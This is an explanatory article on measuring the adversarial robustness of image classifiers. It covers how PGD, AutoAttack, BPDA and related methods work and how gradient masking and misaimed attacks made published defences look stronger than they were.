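# Testing alternative explanations for a gain in adversarial robustness

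## Why can a model look more robust without being more robust?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when somebody deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the model and counting how often its answers stay correct. A new defence can raise that count by removing weaknesses, but the count can also rise for two other reasons. The attack may have become worse at finding weaknesses that are still there, or the attacked inputs may be so close to the model's training data that success on them is weak evidence of success on other inputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to be wrong, in large part because the evaluations are difficult.

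### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within set limits, so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that read the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test collection, with 99.2% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% under a simple attack that could shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

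The "set limits" are part of the threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. For images, the main limit is usually the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. A common value is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

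The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or other models. In a transfer attack, for example, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and applies them unchanged to another. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that evaluators usually use white-box attacks because they are the strongest and so measure a defence most accurately. Carlini and colleagues go further and call for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for the defence being tested. They point out that an off-the-shelf attack has settings chosen for older defences and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness.

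### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly under attack. Ideally an evaluator would check every allowed change to every input. That is almost never feasible, so evaluators search, and the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on a loss function, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and on the gradient of that loss, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would push the loss up. The attack runs as follows:

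1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. (This is the "projection".)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the model's answer is wrong.

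In symbols, x_{t+1} = Π[x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y))], where θ is the model's weights, y is the correct label, L is the loss and Π is the projection.

Adversarial training attacks each batch of inputs during training, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct answers on the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as choosing the weights θ to minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimisation.

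"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" shows how much a robustness score depends on the attack used. It reports results for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Every attack could change each colour value in an image by up to 8 brightness levels. The network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. It scored 64.2% when the seven-step attack was computed on an independently trained copy of the network. The weights of the tested network were the same in every case. Each score under attack is only an upper bound on the network's robustness, so its true robustness could be lower than 45.8%.

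### What AutoAttack adds

PGD leaves choices to the person running it, and bad choices make a model look good. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the fixed step size and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. They assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

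- **APGD-CE** is PGD with an automatic step size. The step starts large. At preset checkpoints the algorithm halves it if progress has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** keeps the automatic step and replaces the loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has nothing to follow. The replacement is a ratio of differences between the model's class scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on it. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
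- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, where PGD looks for the greatest damage within a fixed budget.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and uses no gradients at all.

An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. The variety matters because one attack can miss weaknesses that another exposes. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD-CE left accuracy at 89.48%, while targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to zero. Against another defence, FAB found no adversarial examples, but Square Attack, which has the least information about the model of the four, cut accuracy to 20.44%. Together, the four attacks cut this second defence's accuracy to 18.50%, lower than any of them did alone, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

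Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one model, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13. They offered it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the best possible attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made it the standard test of a public benchmark but also invited adaptive attacks from other researchers, especially where there are signs in AutoAttack's results that it overestimates robustness.

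### Measured gain, true gain and the miss rate

Take a model without random components and run an attack on a set of test inputs. Every input that the model still answers correctly belongs to one of two groups. Either no adversarial example exists within the budget, or one exists and the attack did not find it. The share of inputs in the former group is the true robust accuracy, the score against the best possible attack. The share in the latter is the miss rate. Therefore

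measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + miss rate.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) gave the general form of this identity in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They defined a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true adversarial risk (the average loss under the worst allowed changes) minus the risk that the attack measures. If the loss counts wrong answers, obscurity is the miss rate. They also pointed out that this error has only one direction. A miss rate cannot be negative, so misses can only make a robustness score too high. Testing more images reduces random sampling error, which can push a score either way, but it does not remove this bias.

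Writing the identity for two models and subtracting gives the equation that matters for any claim of improvement:

measured gain = true gain + change in the miss rate.

Some invented numbers, in per cent of test inputs, show how badly this can go:

| | Measured | True | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Defended model | 60 | 39 | 21 |
| Difference | 20 | 1 | 19 |

The evaluator sees only the left-hand column and reports a gain of 20 points, but only one of those points is real. Using the same attack on both models did not prevent this error, because an attack that works well on the baseline can work poorly on the defended model. This can happen through gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them.

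Published cases look much like the invented one. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, which seemed to put it about 20 points ahead of the older, adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, at 47.04%. Under AutoAttack, the newer defence scored 26.93% and the older network 44.04%, so the newer one was 17 points behind. Uesato and colleagues used a stronger attack to cut the robust accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, from 75% to below 10%. At least 65 of the 75 points came from images for which the weaker attack had missed an existing adversarial example.

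For most models nobody can compute the true robust accuracy, but for very small ones it is possible. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) turned the question "does any allowed change alter the answer?" into an optimisation problem that a solver can settle with certainty. For some MNIST classifiers, this gave a definite answer on every test image. Two of these networks were tested with a budget of 0.1. An adversarially trained network had a measured robust accuracy of 90.97% and a true one of 90.26%. A network of a different design, trained to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case loss, had a measured robust accuracy of 95.89% and a true one of 95.62%. The measured gap between the networks is 4.92 points and the true gap is 5.36, so the measurement slightly understates the better network's lead, because the attack missed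 more on the weaker one. Measured robust accuracy can only err by being too high, but the size of the error varies between models, so a measured difference between two models can be too large or too small.

In their results for one network design, trained and tested at budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, PGD's miss rate rose with the budget, from 0.27 to 1.14, 3.09 and 9.76 points. PGD was also far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget. A defence can therefore raise measured robust accuracy without changing true robust accuracy, if it moves the nearest adversarial examples towards the edge of the budget but not beyond it.

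Some measured gains in robustness are real. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used formal verification, which proves facts about a network instead of sampling its behaviour, to find the smallest change to an image of a digit that would make a network classify it as a chosen wrong digit. Across the 35 combinations of image and wrong label that the verifier could finish for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, adversarial training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these minimums are proven, no future attack can succeed on those cases with a smaller change. However, the result comes from a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, and in 7 of the 35 cases the adversarially trained network was easier to fool than the ordinary one.

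### When the number is right and the explanation is wrong

Even if the attack finds every weakness in both models, so that the measured gain equals the true gain, a researcher can still be wrong about what caused it. The inputs that the attack produces may closely resemble inputs from the model's training. The model then handles them as it handles ordinary test images, because it was trained on similar ones. In that case, it would be wrong to credit the gain to a general removal of weaknesses or to a new component.

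Adversarial training shows how narrow a real gain can be. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when attackers could make slightly larger changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) noted in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training only on attacks with a per-pixel limit gives limited robustness to attacks with a different kind of limit, such as a cap on the total change across the image. Neither observation refutes the defence, which claimed robustness only to one kind of change up to a set size. The model looks more robust than it is when someone applies its score to inputs outside that claim.

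*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this idea for inference-time compute, the computation a model spends while answering, for example on longer reasoning. It hypothesizes that this computation protects a model more when the training data better reflect the components of the attacked inputs. The paper compares three related models that answer questions about images: one with no adversarial training, one trained with a budget of 2/255 and one with 8/255. The 8/255 model was also trained on attacked inputs at more stages, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the budget.

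Closeness to the training data is hard to measure. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained robust models on several kinds of image and tested them on a kind absent from training. Robustness carried over, but how well it did so did not correlate well with a standard measure of image similarity. So an investigator who suspects that familiar inputs explain a gain cannot establish this just by noting that the test and training images look alike.

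If a model scores well because the attack was weak, a stronger attack at the same budget will lower the score. A stronger attack won't change the score if the cause is familiar inputs, so the evaluator has to vary the inputs or the training data instead. The two problems can also occur together. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large budget, the networks overfitted to those attacks and showed no robustness to PGD. The good score on one-step attacks came from familiarity, but it also overestimated true robust accuracy, since PGD found adversarial examples within the same limits.

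Experimenters in other sciences address this kind of doubt with controls, which are extra comparisons where they know beforehand what a sound method should find. A positive control is a test case with a known weakness that a sound attack must find. If the attack misses it, the attack's failure against the defence is no evidence of robustness. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) planted such weaknesses in 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed to find them reliably. A placebo control is a version of the defence that replaces its supposed active ingredient with something inert. If the placebo protects the model as well as the real defence, the ingredient does not explain the gain, even if the gain was measured accurately. McDonald and colleagues built a placebo by replacing a meaningful partial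 answer with random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* notes that fields use the term "placebo test" differently. Both kinds of control should meet a requirement from vaccine-safety research. *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series* says that a control is useful only if the biases of the main study are likely to affect it too. A planted weakness that any attack could find would fail this requirement, as would a placebo that differs from the real defence in length as well as content.

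## How can a defence stop an attack without removing the weakness?

PGD finds an adversarial example only if the gradient leads to it. A defence can therefore defeat PGD either by moving misclassified inputs beyond the perturbation budget or by changing the gradient so that it no longer leads to them. The second method is called gradient masking, and it does not make the model more robust. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes the difference geometrically. When a model becomes more robust, inputs lie farther from the decision boundary, the line at which the model's answer changes. In a masked model, the boundary can stay where it was while the gradient stops pointing towards it.

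### A classifier that rounds

For example, a classifier might take one input, a number x between 0 and 1, and answer "1" if x is at least 0.5 and "0" otherwise. An attacker using PGD starts at x = 0.42 and can change x by at most 0.1, in steps of 0.01. The loss for the correct answer, "0", rises with x, so PGD increases x at each step. After eight steps, x reaches 0.50 and the answer changes to "1".

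Suppose a defence now rounds x to the nearest eighth before classifying it. The input 0.42 becomes 0.375, as does every other input between 0.3125 and 0.4375. A small change to x no longer changes the rounded value, so the loss is flat and its gradient is exactly zero. Every PGD step is therefore zero too, and x stays at 0.42 however many steps the evaluator runs. The defence seems to work, even though x = 0.44 rounds to 0.5 and gets the answer "1".

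The adversarial example is now 0.02 away instead of 0.08. Rounding moved the decision boundary from 0.5 to 0.4375, which makes inputs below the boundary easier to flip and inputs above it harder. If inputs are evenly spread, these two effects roughly cancel, but PGD from the original input now fails on both sides of the boundary.

If there were only one number to change, PGD's usual random start would often land past 0.4375. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and random changes to all of them rarely combine to have a harmful effect.

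By the chain rule, dL/dx = dL/dr · dr/dx, where r(x) is the rounded input and L is the loss. This gradient is zero because dr/dx is zero. But r(x) is always close to x, so an attacker can treat dr/dx as 1 when computing the gradient, while still using the real rounding to compute the answer. PGD then goes from 0.42 to 0.43 to 0.44 and succeeds in two steps.

### Shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients

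Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They found three kinds, each with its own correction.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors. The attacker can get around them with the trick from the rounding example, which Athalye and colleagues call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, then replaces it with a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass, when computing the gradient. If the defence returns an image much like the one it received, the stand-in can return its input unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on the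 forward pass as well, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers built an attack for these rows that left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 50% with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). BPDA cut accuracy to 0% with the same budget and to 1% with half of it.

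**Stochastic gradients** arise when a defence makes random choices each time it runs, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. Expectation over Transformation corrects for this by averaging the gradient over many runs. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients: ∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))], where t is the random transformation and f is the classifier.

One defence of this kind randomly rescaled and padded each image. Its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of sizes and paddings, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed set. They optimised over the whole range of random choices and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image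 ten times out of ten.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that run a neural network repeatedly, feeding each output back in. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by one factor per round. Over 100 rounds, factors of 0.5 shrink the gradient to about 10⁻³⁰ of its size, and factors of 1.5 increase it more than 10¹⁷-fold. The attacker can correct for this with a change of variable, searching over some quantity z instead of over images x, with x = h(z). The attacker chooses h to produce only images that the repeated clean-up step g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The clean-up then drops out of the calculation, and the attacker can differentiate f(h(z)) directly.

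Athalye and colleagues used this idea on Defense-GAN, which cleans up an MNIST digit by searching for the most similar image that a generator network can produce. They searched the generator's outputs and found images that looked like the original digit but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect clean-up step would return these images unchanged, so in principle the defence has an accuracy of 0%. The real clean-up step is an imperfect search, and its errors alter the images enough to spoil the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images. This result doesn't show how much of the remaining 55% is due to robustness and how much is due to the attack missing adversarial images that exist.

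### Nine defences from one conference

These techniques came from a case study by Athalye and colleagues. It covered the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

| Defence | What it does | Masking | Accuracy under the new attacks |
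|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns colour values into rows of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered, in part also stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | Stochastic | 0% |
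| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD's outputs | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on attacked images from an earlier model | None found | 15% |

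The defences cannot be ranked from this table because the rows use different image collections and budgets. An attack that "completely" defeats a defence can still fail on a few per cent of images. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a special case because its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence. Defeating it required no correction for masking, because high-confidence adversarial examples computed on the unprotected classifier went undetected.

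Masking can make adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was reported to reach 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the original attack but got 30% with their own, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. They attribute the lower accuracy to training against a comparatively weak attack, which left the model unprepared for a stronger one.

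Athalye and colleagues argue that making attacks harder to compute does not make a model more robust. If adversarial examples take one second to generate against one model and ten seconds against another, they say, the second model is no more robust. The case study supports this view, at least for masking, because the extra effort mostly went into working out the right correction once, after which anyone could run the attack.

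### Masking that nobody designed

All seven of those defences contain a step that an evaluator can identify. Gradient masking can also develop during training in an ordinary differentiable network that has no such step.

Gomes measured this in a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks with a budget of 16/255. The network scored 71% on clean images and 88.5% on images from a one-step attack with the same budget, so the attack made the images easier to classify. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. Plots show that the loss along the gradient direction climbs steeply close to the image and then drops again. A one-step attack moves the full distance at once and so overshoots the peak, while PGD can change direction along the way.

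Training had only lowered the loss on whatever images the one-step attack produced. Moving the decision boundary away from the original images would do that, but so would changing the loss surface so that the attack produces harmless images.

Masking can also be partial. Gomes tested two published training methods, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, which had accuracies of 73.5% and 67.5% under PGD. AutoAttack reduced both to 39%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 34.5% of images with the first method and 28.5% with the second. AutoAttack found no adversarial examples for the remaining 39%, so some of the robustness may be real.

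To measure masking, Gomes compared the direction of a one-step attack with the direction in which PGD ends up. The score is 1 if the directions agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.72 for a network trained on PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 0.07 for the network trained on one-step attacks. However, fully trained networks with no defence also scored between 0.06 and 0.07. A low score is therefore a reason to suspect a defence that seems to work, but it is not enough on its own to establish masking. The same caution applies to the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, who say the signs may not fit every case.

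The most extreme example so far comes from Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2025), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They froze the weights of ordinary classifiers with no robustness and put a small network, originally meant for removing noise from photographs, in front of each one. They then gave this front end very light adversarial training, with at most one pass through the data and a learning rate of around one millionth. The front end barely changed the images, and clean accuracy stayed the same. It was fully differentiable and had a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients pass through a network.

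The results for one classifier design on CIFAR-10 separate two obstacles, the front end and a randomised ensemble that picks one of three models at random each time it runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The adaptive attack is BPDA, with "no change" as the stand-in for the front end. Boytsov and colleagues did not run BPDA where PGD had already succeeded.

| | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | Adaptive attack |
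|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 91 | 0 | 1 | – |
| One model with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Three models at random | 92 | 2 | 76 | – |
| Three models at random, each with front end | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end stops PGD, which needs gradients, but has no effect on Square Attack, which works without them. The ensemble stops Square Attack but not PGD. Square Attack probably fails because it compares one run with the next, and a change can seem to help only because a different model produced the output. With both the front end and the ensemble in place, neither attack has much success, but the adaptive attack still finds an adversarial example within the budget for almost every image.

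The other three attacks in AutoAttack all use gradients, so the combination blocks the whole set. Boytsov and colleagues ran AutoAttack's gradient attacks with averaging over the randomness, followed by Square Attack. Their best ensemble on CIFAR-10 kept 74% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time. Under the adaptive attack it kept 5% or less. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the ensemble kept 63% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the leaderboard's best model, and 0% under the adaptive attack. The gap on CIFAR-10 grew when they started from adversarially trained classifiers. Accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack, but 18.2% on adversarial examples computed on the classifier without its front end and then applied to the whole system.

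These figures come from samples of 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNet, so each can be several points off, but that error is small compared with gaps of 60 or 70 points. None of these ensembles could have entered the RobustBench leaderboard, which does not accept randomised models. The danger is to people who run AutoAttack themselves. When it detects randomness, it prints an easily missed warning that suggests a special version containing only gradient attacks.

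Randomness alone does not explain the failure. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles from three different network designs, with adversarial training and no front ends. Accuracy on the least robust of these ensembles was 64% under plain PGD but 29% under AutoAttack with gradient averaging, about the same as the individual models' accuracy under PGD. So averaging corrects for randomness as long as the gradients are useful.

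It is less clear how the front end masks the gradients. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults and found no infinite or undefined values and no general shrinking towards zero. The front-end models did have more extreme gradients at both ends of the range. They infer masking from its effects, mainly from how easily the attack succeeds once it bypasses the front end. An evaluator who looked only for a suspicious component or numerical faults would have found neither.

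### Attacks that look for the wrong thing

An attack can also have good gradients but fail because it optimises the wrong quantity. This happened with DUCAT, a defence described in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

DUCAT gives every class a partner "dummy" class. A network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 therefore has twenty outputs, including "cat" and "dummy cat". During training, the label for a clean cat image puts 75% of its weight on "cat" and 25% on "dummy cat", while the label for an attacked cat image puts all its weight on "dummy cat". When the trained network outputs "dummy cat", a final step outside the network changes it to "cat". Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and Wang and colleagues reasonably thought this might be because it forces clean and attacked images into the same class.

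Standard attacks look for any answer other than the true one. Write z_y for the network's score for the true class y. The attack tries to make

z_y − max z_i (over all i ≠ y)

negative. The easiest way to do that here is to raise the score of the dummy partner, since training has taught the network to put attacked images there. Suppose that a picture of a cat gets scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog", and that an attack changes these to 3, 6 and 2. By its own standard the attack has succeeded, but the last step turns "dummy cat" into "cat" and the final answer is still right. To fool the whole system, the attack would have to make

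max(z_y, z_dummy) − max z_i (over all other i)

negative. In this invented example that quantity began at 5 − 2 = 3 and ended at 6 − 2 = 4, so the attack moved away from a real success.

None of the corrections for gradient masking would help, since the gradients are accurate. Square Attack wouldn't help either, because it has the same goal as the rest of AutoAttack, so the evaluator has to use an attack with a different goal.

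*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, March 2026) did this with an attack that pushes down the scores of the true class and its dummy partner together. It maximises α · L(y) + (1 − α) · L(dummy), where L(k) is the loss for class k, z_k is its score, and α = 1/(1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_dummy))). The weight α is close to 1 when the true class scores much higher and close to 0 when the dummy does, so most of the weight goes to whichever is ahead. The constant c sets how abruptly the weight shifts, and a smooth shift worked better than an abrupt one.

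They tested DUCAT on top of three forms of adversarial training, with a budget of 8/255. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack. The figures for models without dummy classes come from Wang and colleagues.

| | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 46.74 | 58.61 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70 | 50.18 | 39.83 |
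| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 47.72 | 57.18 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 25.02 | 25.20 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00 | 27.44 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency | 25.39 | 25.66 | 14.21 |

In the top row, a reported gain of about 12 points becomes a loss of about 17, and the gains in the other rows also become losses. The comparison is slightly unfair to DUCAT, because the models without dummy classes were tested only with AutoAttack, but AutoAttack would have to overstate those models' robustness by 7 to 17 points to restore the original order. AutoAttack's weaker results were not due to a lack of computation, since it uses 4,900 steps and DAWA overtook its final result against the top-row defence after three.

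Wang and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem. They tested a version of PGD that aims at one randomly chosen class, which should keep it from drifting into the dummy partner. They found it less effective than ordinary PGD and concluded that ordinary attacks remained the greater danger. But the aimed attack was also weak against models without dummy classes, where it left 72.61% accuracy averaged over four training methods, compared with 52.69% under ordinary PGD. Its failure against DUCAT was therefore poor evidence of robustness. The experiment also hinted at the real problem, because models with dummy classes averaged 72.54% under the aimed attack and so lost the eight-point advantage they had under ordinary PGD.

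Researchers also disagree about what the attacker may know. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's weights but not the last step, which lies outside the network. They point out that the defender could shuffle the pairs of classes and extra outputs, so that an attacker would have to work them out by sending queries. This adds little protection, because an attacker who has the weights can attack a few pictures of cats and see which extra output responds. Athalye and colleagues hold that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries, which is enough to recover the pairs.

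Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. Their defence also doubles the classes, and they ran AutoAttack on a single CIFAR-10 model under three assumptions. The model scored 50.31% when the attacker ignored the last step, and 47.82% when the attacker knew the step existed but had to guess its form. Building the exact step into the attack reduced the score to 40.08%. Standard adversarial training scored 51.52% in the same comparison, so if the attacker had only ignored the last step, the new defence would have looked almost as robust, with clean accuracy of 95.01% instead of 85.10%.

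Levi and Kontorovich reported the lowest of the three scores as their main result, although they considered the attacker that produced it unrealistically powerful. Even that score, 40.08%, may be too high, because their attack takes the larger of the two partners' scores at each step. This amounts to switching abruptly between the partners, which Yu and colleagues found weaker than blending them smoothly.

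## How can an attack be shown to be strong enough?

Researchers exposed weaknesses in thermometer encoding, DUCAT and the randomised front-end ensembles by building better attacks. Someone testing a new defence would already be using a better attack if they had one, but they can look for evidence of whether their current attack is strong enough.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make an evaluator suspect gradient masking. Each conflicts with something that should be true when a white-box attack works properly.

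| Warning sign | Why it signals trouble |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one | Iterative attacks are stronger, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one | An attacker who has the weights could ignore them and run the black-box attack |
| An attack with no perturbation budget fails on some inputs | Without a limit, the attacker can turn any image into one of another class |
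| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none | Following the gradient should beat 100,000 blind guesses |
| A much larger budget does not raise the success rate | Every change that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one |

These checks are easy to run, and they catch gross failures. For example, the black-box Square Attack beat PGD by 87 points against a single classifier with the front end built by Boytsov and colleagues. The attack with no limit on perturbation size is especially informative because the evaluator already knows that true robust accuracy is zero, so any accuracy that remains is the attack's miss rate.

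Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the signs may not fit every case, but many researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence does not mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that use the list this way and then gives a counterexample.

Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds fresh random noise to a network's weights on every run. A weight v becomes v + αη, where η is random noise scaled to the spread of the weights in that layer and α is a strength learned in training. Its inventors had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a standard image network on 100 ImageNet classes, both with and without the noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a budget of 4/255. For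 the last column, they averaged the gradient over 25 runs at each step, the usual correction for randomness.

| | No attack | One-step attack | PGD | PGD, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12 | 61.72 | 50.94 | – |
| With noise | 82.02 | 71.24 | 60.60 | 44.50 |

The network without noise gives the same gradient on every run, so averaging gradients would not change its score. An apparent gain of almost 10 points therefore becomes a loss of more than 6. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise. In all 16, the noise raised accuracy under plain PGD but lowered it below the baseline under PGD with averaged gradients.

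The five signs probably failed to reveal this because the noise made the gradients less accurate but still useful. PGD still beat the one-step attack by more than 10 points, as it should. The signs only concern whether the results come in the right order, and a weakened attack can keep that order while missing adversarial examples for 16% of the images. However, the counterexample depends partly on the inventors' own report that their defence passed. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the list but concede that the longer list may have gaps too.

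### Watching the attack search

The warning signs use only an attack's final success rate. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) examined the attack as it runs. They identified six ways a gradient attack can fail and provided an automatic test and a repair for each.

| What goes wrong | What the indicator detects | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| There is no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a differentiable stand-in (BPDA) |
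| The gradient is mostly noise | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very close to the input | Average over many nearby points or runs |
| The attack throws away its successes | The last point fails, but an earlier point on the path succeeded | Return the best point |
| The attack stops too soon | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
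| The attack targets the wrong model | The result fools the simplified model used for the search but not the real defence | Include every part of the defence |
| The attack gets trapped | Even an attack without a budget fails | Change the loss |

The evaluator starts with the two gradient tests on about ten inputs, since a full attack is pointless until the gradients work. The evaluator then runs the full attack, followed by the next three tests. If these show that a repair is needed, the evaluator makes it and reruns the affected inputs. If the attack still fails for no visible reason, the evaluator removes the budget and tries again.

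Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last point on the path instead of the best one. This is an ordinary programming mistake, and it can throw away successful attacks found earlier on the path.

They applied the indicators to seven published defences, using 100 images for each. The original attacks had left robust accuracies between 32% and 95%, and each triggered at least one indicator. The repaired attacks reduced robust accuracy to between 0% and 9%. PGD triggered no indicators on an undefended network, which had 0% robust accuracy, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%.

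K-winners-take-all has the highest of the repaired scores. This defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the loss change abruptly. The original attack left 67% accuracy. The loss was unstable around all ten inputs checked, the search was unfinished on 11% of the images, and on 23% the attack had found an adversarial example and discarded it. Pintor and colleagues repaired the attack by averaging over 2,000 nearby points, returning the best point and taking more steps, which cut accuracy to 9%. Two attacks from AutoAttack left 35% and 28%. The repaired attack's search was still unfinished on 6% of the images, so 9% may be too high.

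The wrong-model indicator would probably have caught DUCAT as well, since standard attacks fooled its network but not the whole system.

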